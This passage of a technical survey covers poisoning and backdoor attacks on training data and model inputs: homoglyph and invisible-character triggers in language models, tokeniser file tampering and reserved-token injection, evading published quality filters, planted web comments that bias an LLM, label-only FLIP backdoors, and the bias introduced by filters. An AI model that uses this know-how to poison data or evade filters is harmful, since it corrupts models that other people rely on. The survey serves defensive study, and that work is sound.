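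Checking a random sample takes less work, but only works against large attacks. If 5% of the pictures are poisoned, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If the attacker needs to poison only 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. Reviewers would also have to look at both the resized picture and the full-size one, which they need to label fine details correctly.

Area averaging needs no reviewers and makes a hidden picture likely to show at full size, though it causes some blurring. However, the evidence comes from tests of the scaling attack itself. Quiring and Rieck used only bilinear resizing in their poisoning experiments, so they did not measure how much averaging would reduce a backdoor's success.

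Trail of Bits prefer to limit the size of uploads so that no shrinking is necessary, and advise against searching for the least vulnerable resizing method. A size limit may suit a chatbot, but a team that applied one when assembling a dataset would lose most photographs from modern phones, and the remaining pictures could be unrepresentative.

Another defence compares what a model reads in a picture at several sizes. Zhao and colleagues found that this check cut the success rate of their hidden instructions from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had one chance to adapt to it. The check rejected none of the clean pictures in the test. Generic changes to the input gave little protection. These results are for hidden text in pictures given to a model during use. A black square in the corner of a training picture might not change the model's reading enough to trigger the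 check.

Defenders can also use resizing. In *Lite-BD* (2026), the defender shrinks and re-enlarges each picture submitted to a trained model to damage any trigger. On CIFAR-10, stronger shrinking weakened the backdoor but also reduced the model's accuracy, so the defender has to choose a moderate amount of shrinking.

### Altered characters and trained models

Text attacks exploit the difference between the characters on a screen and the codes that a model receives. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а look alike but have different code points, and a zero-width space has a code point but no visible shape. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes experiments with such characters that Nicholas Boucher and three colleagues published in 2022.

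The team tested invisible characters, look-alike letters, deletion characters that hide extra letters, and control characters that make text display in a different order from how it is stored. In one example of reordering, a person sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, so a translation system produces a French sentence about account 4321.

In all of these tests, the team submitted altered text to eight already trained models from companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM, without access to the models' internals. A search program chose where to make up to five alterations in each text. One alteration often reduced performance considerably, and three made most models practically useless.

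Some kinds of alteration cut the performance of IBM's toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%. The team also tried to force a chosen answer from a Facebook model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. With five alterations, the team succeeded in up to 80% of attempts. Unaltered text would give the chosen answer about a third of the time, since the model has three possible answers and the team aimed for each in turn.

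Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on two models that identify names and emotions. Boucher suggests that the tokenisers probably ignored these characters, or that the training data already contained them. A small preprocessing choice may therefore have protected those models by accident.

He also found that look-alike letters and reordering almost always changed which web pages Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard cited. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that more recent models recognise many look-alikes and restore the original character, but that most popular models failed on one variant of the digit 7 that people read easily.

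### Altered characters in training data

Boucher lists invisible poisoning of training sets as a possible use of these characters but does not test it. Other researchers have designed backdoors of this kind. In *BadNL* (2020), the triggers range from changes within a single word to whole sentences, and the character-level triggers can include zero-width spaces. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), the attacker swaps some letters for look-alikes, so the sentence looks ordinary to a reviewer. The tokeniser does not recognise the altered words and produces an unusual run of tokens, which the model can learn to associate with the attacker's chosen output.

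Such triggers work only if preprocessing leaves the characters unchanged. A script that deletes zero-width spaces before training would remove the trigger from the poisoned examples, but any false labels would remain.

The attacker in *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) is a data supplier who slips a small number of poisoned texts into a clean training collection. As with the image attacks, knowing the preprocessing matters more than knowing the model. The supplier must know the tokeniser but need not know the model's size, weights or training settings, and can prepare the texts on a separate public model that shares the tokeniser. An insider would know which tokeniser the company uses, and an outside supplier could often find out from the documentation.

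A weakness that appears when a model is in use can also let bad data into a training set. If a team filters web text with a toxic-comment classifier, altered comments that fool the classifier will enter the dataset. Boucher's results show that a classifier can be fooled this way, but he did not train another model on the text that got through.

### Defences for text

The obvious defence is to convert all text to a standard form before training. No single conversion deals with every kind of alteration.

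| Defence | Zero-width characters | Look-alike letters | Reordered text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Remain | Nearly all remain | Remains | Very little |
| NFKC | Remain | Replaces full-width letters, but not Cyrillic а | Remains | Can change meaning, as when 10² becomes 102 |
| Deleting invisible and control characters | Removes them | Remain | Shows the stored order | Damages some legitimate text |
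| Mapping look-alikes to common letters | Remain | Replaces those on the list | Remains | A long list to maintain, and possible damage to foreign words |
| Drawing the text and reading it back | Removes them | Corrects most | Restores the displayed order | Reading errors and computing time |

Deleting invisible characters is easy, and Boucher notes that they generally affect formatting rather than meaning. This is less true of Persian, where writers use a zero-width character to separate parts of a word. Deleting these characters from all text would remove some attacks on English text but introduce spelling errors into Persian.

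Boucher also suggests checking for words that mix alphabets. People often mix languages in a sentence but seldom mix Latin and Cyrillic letters in one word. The check misses look-alikes within an alphabet, such as a lower-case l and a capital I, and words written entirely in the wrong alphabet. Automatically discarding flagged words would let an attacker make text disappear, so he recommends stopping and raising an alarm where the application allows it.

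His team tested the last defence in the table by converting each text to an image and running optical character recognition (OCR) on it. This stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack on a translation model, and most look-alike attacks. It also lowered the model's translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the OCR software misread some of that text. If OCR were used in assembling a dataset, similar mistakes would become permanent errors in the training examples.

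*Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a backdoor that makes OCR software insert invisible characters when a picture contains a trigger. A team that used compromised software to clean its text could add the characters it wanted to remove, so teams should check for invisible characters after OCR as well as before.

### Tampering with tokeniser files

A tokeniser usually comes with a plain text file that lists each token and its number. Editing this file is much easier than making a precise change to a model's weights, and hundreds of models may share one tokeniser. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* demonstrates an attack in which changing one entry gives the word "deny" the number that belongs to "allow". When the user types "deny all unauthorized users", the model receives "allow all unauthorized users". An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers by changing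 how the software turns numbers back into words.

The attacker needs permission to change the file in the public repository, on the user's machine, or while the software is being packaged. Someone who can redirect the program to a different folder can get the same result without changing the original file. Annotators and people who post pictures online don't normally have this much access.

NVIDIA's example is a use-time attack. The model has already learned what each number means, so changing the list afterwards causes a mismatch. Swapping the numbers for "deny" and "allow" before training would cause no problem if the team trained a new model from scratch and ran it with the altered file, because the numbers are arbitrary. If both words received the same number, however, the model could distinguish them only by their context.

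Attackers can also exploit a tokeniser without altering it. Chat models reserve certain tokens as markers, such as for the start of the user's message, and an attacker may try to type text that the tokeniser converts into one of them. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports a test of this attack during model use, with 16,415 variants of the markers made with zero-width characters, full-width letters, Unicode normalisation and other changes. Without a defence, 27.3% of the variants put a reserved token into the model's input. An existing protective setting cut this to 5.1%, though the figure for one Qwen model was 18.3%. The paper's proposed tokeniser, which guarantees that typed text cannot produce a reserved token, cut it to zero without changing how ordinary prompts were split.

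### Which checks catch a changed file

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends signed files and hashes for a model's whole supply chain, including the tokeniser. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, so a team can approve one version of the tokeniser, record its hash and refuse to load any other version. This takes negligible computation, but someone has to review every legitimate update, since that changes the hash too.

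NVIDIA recommends checking the tokeniser file while the system is running, because a single check of the stored file will miss a change made just before the program loads it, or a program that loads a file from another folder. It also advises teams to log the token numbers as well as the text, because a text-only log might show a sensible instruction followed by a baffling answer without revealing the cause.

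Converting a sentence to tokens and back is a weaker check than comparing its token numbers with a trusted record. It can expose two words that share a number, but an attacker can arrange the tokeniser's file so that the altered numbers turn back into the original words. Comparing the numbers would still reveal the change.

A hash cannot show that the approved file was safe. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes an attack on developers who transplant a tokeniser, giving one model the vocabulary of another. The attacker plants a token in the donor model, which still passes ordinary performance checks, and the damage appears only after the transplant. On one test prompt, the receiving model produced only the planted token, 256 times in a row. Every hash would match because the developer had received exactly the files the attacker published, so only a test of the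 combined model would reveal the fault.

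## Audits of how cleaning, normalising and filtering bias real datasets

Cleaning and filtering often remove much of the data that a team collects. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that processing removed about half of the collected web pages because they were not in English, 24% of the remainder for poor quality, and 12% as duplicates. If filters remove one group's writing more often than another's, the dataset no longer represents people as the web did, even if every surviving page is intact.

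An audit can measure the bias a preprocessing step introduces by comparing the data before and after the step and calculating what share of each group's examples was removed. This takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the model is any worse as a result. It also requires a way to identify the groups, usually a classifier that makes mistakes of its own. Alternatively, auditors can train one model with the step and another without it, then compare the two. This shows the step's effect on a model, but only for the model sizes and tasks tested.

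### A blocklist and African American Language

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language in 12 open collections of training text. This variety of English has its own grammar, including the habitual "be" in "He be driving". A classifier developed on Twitter posts flagged 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in these collections. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection limited to pages rated as educational, it flagged 0.0009%.

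The developers of C4, one of the collections, took English pages from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that they dropped lines that did not end in punctuation, documents with fewer than five sentences, and any document containing a word from a blocklist of obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues also released a version made without the blocklist, which allows a direct comparison of the data before and after that filter.

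The version without the blocklist has 395 million documents, of which the classifier flagged 447,032 as African American Language. The version with it has 365 million, of which 280,604 were flagged. The blocklist removed 37% of the flagged documents but under 8% of all documents.

That 37% should be treated with caution because the classifier was often wrong. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 texts and found features of African American Language in only 23% to 45% of the flagged ones, depending on the classifier's confidence. Oddly, the rate was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of rappers. However, measurements with a separate tool for detecting grammatical features showed that every feature became less frequent after the blocklist was applied, so the loss extended beyond such lists.

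The blocklist removed many texts that the annotators considered unsuitable for a language model to produce. They still judged 28.9% of the texts they examined in the filtered version inappropriate. These texts had often passed the filter because the writer had respelled a listed word or replaced some of its letters with asterisks. The annotators agreed very little on what was inappropriate, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

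Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on more than 235,000 web documents, half in African American Language and half in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters gave the texts in African American Language lower average scores. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were developed using Wikipedia, which is written in mainstream English, as an example of good writing. The mainstream texts were about 50% longer on average, which may explain part of the gap. Average scores also don't show how many documents a filter would remove at a developer's chosen cut-off.

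### Filters and mentions of women

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, examined which people filters remove from text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl and matched the names in them to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and birthplace. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, two thirds of them of Western men. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

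| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

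The word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, partly because it filtered out pornography. The words it matched most often included "sex", "porn" and "nude", and pornographic actor was the occupation that the harm filters removed most often among Western women. A team may well want to exclude those pages. But the filters also disproportionately removed mentions of post-colonial women who worked as models, which is harder to defend as harm reduction.

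The two quality classifiers removed far more text and had the opposite effect, since they removed mentions of men more often. OpenWebText, the standard of quality for one of them, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Neither classifier was good at removing toxic text. The one modelled on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the share of harmful sentences rose by about a quarter.

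Different toxicity filters also remove different text. Profanity Check, another common tool, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. A developer who picks one of them is therefore deciding, perhaps unknowingly, which kinds of harm matter.

This method covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and it measures who is written about, not who is writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, cites 2024 work by Lucy and colleagues for the broader claim that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics.

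### What quality classifiers count as quality

The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu shows how such preferences arise. A large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model, which needs little enough compute to score billions of pages, then learned to predict those ratings. The standard version of the dataset keeps pages that score at least 3.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, ran this classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Science scored among the highest, as one would expect. But a single cut-off keeps many more pages from some subjects than from others, which matters to anyone who wants a model to work in a low-scoring subject.

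Some of the error comes from the large model's ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 documents using the same instructions as the model, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower. These were the documents whose classifier scores changed most when the text was rewritten, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Quality filters can give low scores to useful text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German training data, reports that most low-scoring FineWeb-Edu samples did have faults, but some contained useful information that was not presented as teaching material. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that its quality filter, which checks how many of a document's five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia, gives lower scores to news with many Somali proper nouns.

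*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found no English-centred bias in classifiers adapted from English to judge the quality of data in other languages. They performed as well as classifiers built for those languages. However, scores shifted for languages missing from the classifier's training data, so a single cut-off could still be stricter for some languages than for others.

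### Filtering picture collections

Developers of large image collections usually filter image-caption pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Pairs that score below a threshold, such as 0.3, are discarded. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) notes that most large public collections of this kind, including LAION-5B and DataComp-1B, were built with CLIP.

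A low CLIP score can mean that the caption is wrong, or that CLIP learned little about what the picture shows. For example, a photograph of a regional dish captioned with its correct local name might score 0.25 and be filtered out if that name was rare in CLIP's training data, while a stock photograph captioned "pizza" might score 0.35 and stay.

Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited CLIP filtering on DataComp's CommonPool, the pool of 12.8 billion pairs from which DataComp-1B was selected. They found that the filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ identity and to non-Western regions. Some groups already rare in the pool therefore became rarer. The developers of LAION and DataComp had justified the filter by how well the resulting models scored on benchmarks such as ImageNet classification, which would not reveal this loss.

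### How an outlier rule can remove a minority

The same problem occurs in a simpler form in tables of numbers. Many teams delete outliers, values so far from the average that they look like mistakes. Suppose a lender records the weekly working hours of 1,000 applicants. Group A has 900 applicants, who mostly have one full-time job, and group B has 100, who more often work part-time or have two jobs. Hours in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of 40, but the standard deviation is 5 hours in group A and 10 in group B.

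The variance of the whole table is 0.9 × 5² + 0.1 × 10² = 32.5, so its standard deviation is about 5.7 hours. A common rule deletes any record more than two standard deviations from the average, which here means anyone who works fewer than 28.6 or more than 51.4 hours.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants before the rule | 900 | 100 |
| Distance from the average to the limit, in the group's own standard deviations | 2.28 | 1.14 |
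| Share deleted | 2.3% | 25% |
| Applicants after the rule | 880 | 75 |

Although every deleted value was correct, Group B loses a quarter of its members and shrinks from 10% of the table to 7.8%. The remaining members are also unrepresentative, because the standard deviation of their hours has fallen from 10 to about 6. A model trained on this table would learn very little about applicants with two jobs.

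A limit of three standard deviations would delete fewer people, but almost all of them would be from group B (about nine, compared with fewer than one from group A). If the lender applied the two-standard-deviation rule within each group, both groups would lose about 4.6% of their members and group B would still make up 10% of the table.

*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual text dataset, takes a similar approach. Its developers kept some limits the same for every language, such as the permitted share of duplicated lines. They adjusted others for each language, including the limits on average word length, because a limit that suits English would remove ordinary pages in a language with long compound words. They compared several ways of setting these limits by training models on the filtered data.

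Missing values can cause the same problem as outliers. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) studies tasks such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It warns that deleting or filling in incomplete rows, as many software libraries do by default, can bias the sample when one group leaves more questions unanswered than another. According to *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019), randomly deleting examples of the more common outcome to balance a dataset can also have unwanted effects on fairness.

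The order of the cleaning steps can also affect fairness. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) combined removing poisoned rows, removing duplicates, and correcting for unfairness between groups. It measured fairness by comparing how often the model gave each group a positive prediction. On one of its two datasets, the result was less fair when the correction came first, since later deletions could upset the balance the correction had created. These studies of tabular data are several years old and used standard research datasets, so they show that the effects can occur but not how large they are in current systems.

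### The case for filtering

Unfiltered data is still a poor alternative, because much of the web is spam, boilerplate and repeated text. The best evidence for filtering comes from training models with and without it. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes from scratch on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random sample. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) filtered individual lines instead of whole pages, and GPT-2 models trained on the result scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, with up to 25% less data.

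However, which dataset is better depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, whose filter was modelled on instruction-following examples and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on academic questions, and DCLM on tests of common sense. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better result on both kinds of test.

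The effect of filtering can also change with model size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared FineWeb-Edu with the more lightly filtered RefinedWeb on tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. Educational filtering raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points in a 240-million-parameter model and lowered it by 4.4 points in a one-billion-parameter model. A developer who tested filters only on a small model could choose the wrong one for a large model.

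Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which models trained on data without toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity. This is a problem if the same model is later used to moderate comments.

### What a known filter tells an attacker

An attacker can also learn from a published filter what kind of material it will keep. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the filtering rules for FineWeb, the large collection of web text from which FineWeb-Edu was selected. The rules include the minimum score for English and the share of lines that must end in punctuation. An unpublished filter may also be easy to guess, because many image datasets rely on the same CLIP model. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), researchers blended company logos into training pictures and found that the pictures' CLIP scores hardly changed, so a CLIP filter would be unlikely to remove them.

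Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose for all three classifiers, and in all 26 subject areas for the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages passed a filter that had rejected the originals. The rewriting may have made some pages clearer or introduced errors, so not every reversal was necessarily a mistake.

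Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested material that people already use against AI developers. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to serve to programs that collect training data. Three annotators checked a sample by hand and found faults, such as misused functions or reversed logic, in 66.5% of the code documents. The filters for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing language models, still passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. For text, the results varied greatly between pipelines.

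| Text passing the filters | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages, in any language | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Most rejections came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, and the same rule removed genuine documentation even more often than the text with errors. The filters responded to the form of the text, which both kinds shared, so the low figures do not show that they detected the errors.

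To test the effect of form alone, Zhang and colleagues generated web pages of meaningless text and changed one property of the layout at a time. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9% of the pages when paragraphs ended in full stops and 16.4% when they didn't. DCLM's learned classifier rejected all the pages in both versions. An attacker who controls a whole page can therefore make it much more likely to pass a pipeline's filters by knowing one rule, but the same change may not work on a different pipeline.

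Some of this material has already entered real datasets. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such tools in Common Crawl's snapshots for the first half of 2026. They also searched a part of FineWeb containing 443 million documents and found one page. They did not train a model on the material, so its effect is unknown.

An attacker who can only post comments on other people's pages has much less control. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this attack on the pipeline for Dolma 3, another open text collection, without posting anything on real sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. The chance that a random page would carry a planted comment into the dataset was therefore 0.034 × 0.719 ×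 0.055, or about 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the public filters. A language model rewrote the comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived. The rewritten comments did not survive significantly more often, probably because the filters score whole pages and the planted comments in the main simulation averaged fewer than 40 words. An attacker might gain more by choosing pages that are likely to pass than by choosing words, but the experiment did not test that.

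Even a little surviving text can affect a model. In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which a fixed share of the tokens came from texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When that share was 0.001%, their largest model preferred the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the gap to about two percentage points. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

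Ordinary filters catch some attacks. A quality classifier rated every poisoned text in *Winter Soldier* (2025) as low quality, although the researchers had not tried to make the texts look natural. Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training, which can help. When Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages, strings of random characters survived in about 1% of cases, but false claims in fluent prose survived in 65%.

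Keeping the filters secret would make an attacker's work harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from auditing the filters for bias. Many developers already withhold their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms. Secrecy would have done little to stop the planted comments, because access to the filters gave that attacker no measurable advantage.

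Filters can also be designed to find poisoned data. *TraceGuard* (2026) looks for patterns shared across many pairs of images and captions, because poisoned examples need some common influence to change what a model learns. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations, but it also removes good examples from clean datasets, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem. Graf and colleagues suggest using information about the text's origin, for example by separating readers' comments from the main article before filtering. A developer could then discard the comments or filter them more strictly, though this would lose some of the web's most conversational writing.

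## Experiments with corrupted class labels

Annotators who sort examples into fixed categories, such as "truck" and "deer", usually cannot change the examples, but they can mislabel them, by mistake or on purpose. Honest mistakes are so common that a team cannot treat every wrong label as a sign of an attack.

### How many labels are already wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten popular image, text and audio datasets. They used confident learning, which compares each label with the predictions of a model that has not trained on that label, and flags the labels that look unlikely. They then showed flagged examples to paid workers, five per example, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, 51% of the labels checked this way were wrong.

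The label error rate averaged at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. The rate was 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.83% for ImageNet. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged. Most of the figures are for test sets, and the rates in training sets may differ.

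Honest errors tend to follow patterns. For example, an annotator is more likely to call a tiger a cheetah than a CD player. Models can learn these patterns, and Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced the mistakes more often than smaller models did.

An attacker who changed 2% of ImageNet's labels would probably add fewer errors than the dataset already contains. On CIFAR-10, the same attack would add errors at nearly four times the rate that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed, but a team would notice the increase only if it knew the normal error rate.

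### Why it matters which labels are wrong

Suppose a spam filter gives each message a suspicion score from 1 to 100 and has to learn a cut-off. The training set has one message at each score. Messages scoring 50 or below are legitimate and the rest are spam, so the best cut-off is 50.

Suppose careless annotators get ten labels wrong, at scores 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The correct cut-off of 50 disagrees with these ten labels, but every other cut-off disagrees with more, so the filter still learns it. Moving the cut-off to 55, for example, would fix one disagreement and create four.

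An attacker with ten labels to change would instead mark the spam scoring 51 to 60 as legitimate. A cut-off of 60 then fits every label, so nothing looks wrong during training, and the filter lets through all new spam with those scores. Random errors can also do harm if they are numerous or the dataset is small, but they rarely push the boundary so far in one direction.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* that an attacker could use corrupted labels against support vector machines, a type of classifier then in wide use. These classifiers draw their boundary using only some of the training examples, called support vectors, so the labels of those examples are obvious targets. They also proposed a defence that corrects the table of similarities the classifier computes between examples.

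*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) treated label flipping as an optimisation problem in which the attacker has a fixed number of labels to change and looks for the most damaging ones. The chosen flips made the classifiers significantly worse. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) extended the tests to more kinds of support vector machine and to artificial and real data.

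Testing a classifier on clean data will usually reveal an attack that reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs, but usually won't reveal a backdoor.

### FLIP, a backdoor made only of labels

Most backdoor attacks on image models change the pictures. The attacker may keep the correct label, as in the clean-label attack described earlier, or add a false one, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls a dirty-label attack. A team that collects its own pictures and sends them out only for labelling might therefore feel safe from backdoors.

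*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) shows that annotators on a crowdsourcing platform can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by changing some of the training labels and none of the images. The trigger for the backdoor never appears in the training set. The attackers add it to an image only once the model is in use. In the main experiment, the trigger is a faint wave pattern, and the attackers want the model to classify any truck with that pattern as a deer.

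Each step of training a neural network slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to fit a batch of pictures and labels. Two different batches can have nearly the same effect. The attack, called FLIP, exploits this by searching for false labels that make training on ordinary pictures change the model in much the same way as training on pictures with the trigger would.

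The attacker first trains a private model with a conventional backdoor, using trucks that have the trigger and the label "deer", and saves its parameters at many points along the way. From a saved point θₖ, the attacker then compares two possible training steps. One uses the poisoned batch and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses clean pictures with adjustable labels and leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise

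‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².

The numerator measures how far apart the two results are. Dividing by the size of the first step stops the large changes early in training from dominating. If the value were zero at every step, training on clean pictures would reproduce the backdoored model exactly.

At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. Annotators have to pick one category, so FLIP finds the images whose mixtures most strongly favour a wrong class and labels them as that class.

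Changing 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels (2%) gave the attack a success rate of 99.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell 1.7 percentage points, from 92.38% to 90.68%. A team that had never trained on the correct labels would have no reason to find 90.68% suspicious.

The attack was much less successful in some other settings:

| Dataset | Model | Trigger | 300 labels | 1,000 labels | 1,500 labels |
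|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Wave pattern | 54.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Patches in the corners | 95.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Three altered pixels | 6.0% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Wave pattern | 32.2% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | Wave pattern | 9.2% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | Wave pattern | 24.7% | 82.2% | 95.2% |
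| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Wave pattern | 29.9% | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Wave pattern | 31.6% | 56.0% | 57.0% |

All three datasets consist of small pictures. For comparison, Jha and colleagues also relabelled randomly chosen pictures of trucks as deer. Planting a backdoor this way took roughly ten times as many false labels.

### What the attacker has to know

In the experiments reported in the table, the attacker knows the training images, the type of model and the training method. Jha and colleagues then relaxed these conditions. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 also worked on a ResNet-18, where 1,500 of them gave a success rate of 98%. When the user instead trained only the last layer of a large pre-trained model, the success rate fell to 40%.

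The attack depended more on knowing the training images than on knowing the model, and it weakened as the attacker knew a smaller share of the images. FLIP is therefore a more realistic threat from a labelling contractor or an insider than from a single annotator, who sees only a small part of the dataset. Jha and colleagues also designed a stronger version for cases where another model supplies the labels, since a model can return mixtures of labels that a human annotator cannot.

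### How visible the false labels are

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 false labels and got a success rate of 99.7%. They could not reproduce the result for the patch trigger, which succeeded only 32.4% of the time, but they put a patch in one corner instead of all four.

Of the 1,500 pictures with false labels, 1,297 were trucks, and 1,209 had the new label "deer". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so about a quarter of all trucks had a wrong label, and almost a fifth of the pictures labelled "deer" showed something else. Anyone who checked 20 random pictures from the "deer" folder would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake.

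Checking a few pictures from each class would therefore probably expose this attack. This check would be less effective for classes that people often confuse, such as dogs and cats in blurry pictures. It would take longer on a dataset with thousands of classes, because the team would not know which class the attacker had chosen.

### What a majority vote prevents

The FLIP experiments assume that the attacker's labels go straight into the training set. Many teams instead ask several annotators about each item and use the majority answer. Suppose three annotators label each item, the team assigns them at random from a large pool, and 10% of the pool are colluding. The colluders control an item when they fill at least two of its three places, which happens with probability

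3(0.1²)(0.9) + 0.1³ = 0.028.

They control 2.8% of the items. With five annotators per item they would need three places, and their share would drop to about 0.9%.

On a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, 2.8% is 1,400 items, more than the 1,000 that FLIP needed. However, FLIP picks the most useful 1,000 pictures from the whole dataset, and colluders who were assigned pictures at random would control only 28 of those on average. They could look for the best candidates among their own 1,400, but to change 1,000 labels they would have to use most of them. Jha and colleagues found that the attack was significantly weaker when they chose the pictures at random. They did not test it against voting.

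The colluders would also need to know which items they share. About 24% of items would have exactly one colluder, and a colluder who lied on those items would be outvoted and build up a record of disagreeing with everyone else.

This calculation assumes that honest annotators are always right. If they disagree, one colluder can decide the result, and if they share a bias, they can outvote a correct answer without any attack. The same arithmetic applies when annotators vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, although more of those votes are likely to be close.

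### Attacks on reliability scores

A majority vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining answers, weights annotators by their estimated reliability. It starts with provisional answers, estimates how often each annotator agrees with them, uses those estimates to weight the votes and update the answers, and repeats until the results settle.

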